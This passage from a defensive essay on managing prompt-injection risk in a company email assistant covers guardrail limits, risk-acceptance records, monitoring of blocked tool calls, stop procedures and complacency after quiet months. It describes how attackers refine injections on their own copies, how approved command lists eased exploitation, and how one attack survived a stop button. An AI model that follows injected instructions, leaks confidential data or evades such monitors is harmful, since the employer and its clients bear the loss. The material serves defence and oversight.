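*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what a finite set of rules can prove, to AI guardrails. NIST summarises the result as showing that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how rare successful prompts are or how to find them, so it can't settle whether a 0.11% chance per message is too high. It also doesn't mean that a misled model can use a tool it lacks.

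Vassilev advises making new attacks require more resources than attackers have, through constant testing and updates. This fits a decision based on measured rates. But he also recommends limiting the impact of an attack and recovering quickly, because he expects some attacks to succeed. The guidance from the six agencies gives even more weight to limiting harm. It recommends "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and evaluation methods mature.

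Requiring a fixed limit for all irreversible harm would be impractical. Nobody can take back a sent email, so the rule would cover even a message with the wrong meeting time. It makes more sense to apply the rule when the harm is both irreversible and larger than the employer can bear, such as the email assistant leaking the sales figures. Measured rates are good enough for labelling mail or saving drafts.

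The assessor should also test each fixed limit, such as a list of permitted commands, on the assumption that the model is fully misled. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP. Fogel said that in some attacks, these lists had made exploitation easier because the commands the agent needed were already approved.

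Some tasks can't be done under the restrictions needed to make them safe. If the employer wants the assistant to send confidential figures to any new client without review, no recipient list can allow that and also rule out a leak to a stranger. Under David C's test, the employer should then not give the assistant that task unless the employer can tolerate the leak.

### What the written decision contains

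A written decision lets a later reader check what the owner knew and agreed to. The one for the email assistant might look like this:

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | 200 employees; named versions of the model, system prompt and tools; access to mail, project files and stored web pages; no payment tool |
| Evidence | Map of sources and sinks; number of test cases, attempts and successes; separate tests of each fixed limit; known gaps |
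| Accepted outcomes | Misfiled mail and wrong summaries; no more than one misleading message a year to an approved contact |
| Refused outcomes | Any transfer of the sales figures outside the company; the assistant has no access to them |
| Owner | The sales director, by name, and a deputy with the same authority |
| Monitoring | Which events raise an alert, who receives it, and how quickly they must respond |
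| Stop procedure | Who can stop the assistant, how they cut off its access, and how staff work without it |
| Events that reopen the decision | A new tool, model, data source or group of users; an incident; a relevant published attack; six months without a review |

The accepted outcomes need the most care, because an entry such as "residual risk: low" lets each reader imagine a different outcome. If the owner isn't willing to write "the assistant may send a client's contract to the wrong approved contact", the employer hasn't accepted that risk and needs another control.

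The evidence should also include unfavourable results, such as attacks that worked before the latest change. If a rate comes from a supplier's system card, the entry should record that the supplier tested its model, not this application.

### Blocked calls as early warnings

David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He expects most attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it succeeds.

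With the invented figures, a quick response would cut the attacker's chance of success from 42% to about 11%. The attacker's 500 messages would produce about five harmful calls, and the controls would block most of them. The 42% assumes that nobody looks at the blocked calls. If the first blocked call instead makes the employer suspend the assistant until the employer has shut the attacker out, the attacker succeeds only if the controls miss the first harmful call.

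Finding that call among false alarms is difficult because staff cannot investigate every block with the same care. If the assistant made one tool call for each of the 200,000 monthly messages, and a reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of those calls, as an early version of Anthropic's classifier did, staff would face 9,600 false alarms a year. The 120 hostile messages in the average year would add about one correctly blocked call.

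The employer should therefore save urgent alerts for patterns that ordinary work rarely produces. Examples are an attempt to send a confidential file to an address that came from an outsider's email, the same unfamiliar recipient in several employees' blocked calls, and repeated failures after messages from one sender. The other blocked calls can go into a weekly review.

A careful attacker might leave no failures to find, because someone who can buy the same assistant can practise on their own copy and send the company only the injection that works. The company therefore also needs alerts on successful calls that match a severe pattern.

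Logs create a new risk because they contain private mail and the attacker's text. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that protects users' privacy as an open research problem. The employer can restrict who reads the logs, set a deletion date, and prevent the assistant from searching or changing them. If another language model summarises the logs, it should have no powerful tools, since it could also follow the attacker's instructions.

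### Stopping and restarting the assistant

The stop procedure has to work even when the assistant doesn't respond. Pressing the stop button didn't end one attack on Copilot Cowork, so the employer also needs a way to revoke the assistant's credentials and block its network access from outside. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend building ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and practising them in drills. A drill might reveal that the only person who can revoke the mail credential is on holiday.

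People may be too slow to stop some attacks. Fogel argues that monitoring must be as fast as the agents, because an attack can unfold within minutes. The employer could suspend sending automatically after a severe alert, while employees continue to read and search their mail. False alarms would cause delays, but the suspension would be easy to undo.

After stopping the assistant, the employer should preserve the logs before anyone deletes the hostile message. The employer then needs to find out which other mailboxes received the message and whether the assistant copied any of it into a document or an email it sent. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before they restart an agent. If the employer restores the assistant while a copy of the injection remains in a shared folder, the attack may start again.

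They also recommend setting criteria for near misses, events that could foreseeably have led to an incident but didn't. A near miss matters most when luck prevented the harm. If the assistant tried to send a contract to a stranger and the message bounced because the address was misspelled, the controls failed even though nothing leaked. The owner should review this as seriously as a completed leak.

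### When nothing goes wrong

Months without an incident can persuade an employer that its controls are stronger than they are. Johann Rehberger calls this the normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how organisations get used to breaking their own safety rules when nothing bad happens. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger. Seals had shown damage on earlier shuttle flights that returned safely, and NASA kept flying until a seal failed in 1986.

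Rehberger, quoted in Willison (2025), warns that companies confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Over time, they give model output more power or skip human oversight because it worked last time. Willison had worried that nobody would take prompt injection seriously until a case of real economic harm made headlines.

With the invented figures, seeing no completed actions in a year is only weak evidence that the rate is low. At 0.132 completed actions a year, the chance of a year without one is about 88%. If the true rate were ten times higher, the chance would still be 27%. Seeing none therefore favours the lower rate by only about three to one, and by less if the employer might not notice a leak.

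Small changes can make the original decision obsolete. An administrator might add a few domains to the approved list, a team might connect a new tool, and staff might switch off approval steps that have never caught a problem. Each change may be reasonable, but together they can recreate the access that the owner refused. The employer should count these changes and show the total to the owner at each review.

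The owner should also review the decision when the model changes, even if the supplier reports that the new model resists injection better. The new model may be better at carrying out an attacker's task, or respond differently to the existing system prompt. A review can also lead to fewer restrictions. For example, if a new design can keep confidential data out of messages to strangers, the owner might let the assistant write to new clients. The owner should test the new design before making that change, because a year without reported leaks is almost no evidence about the risk of a permission the assistant didn't have.
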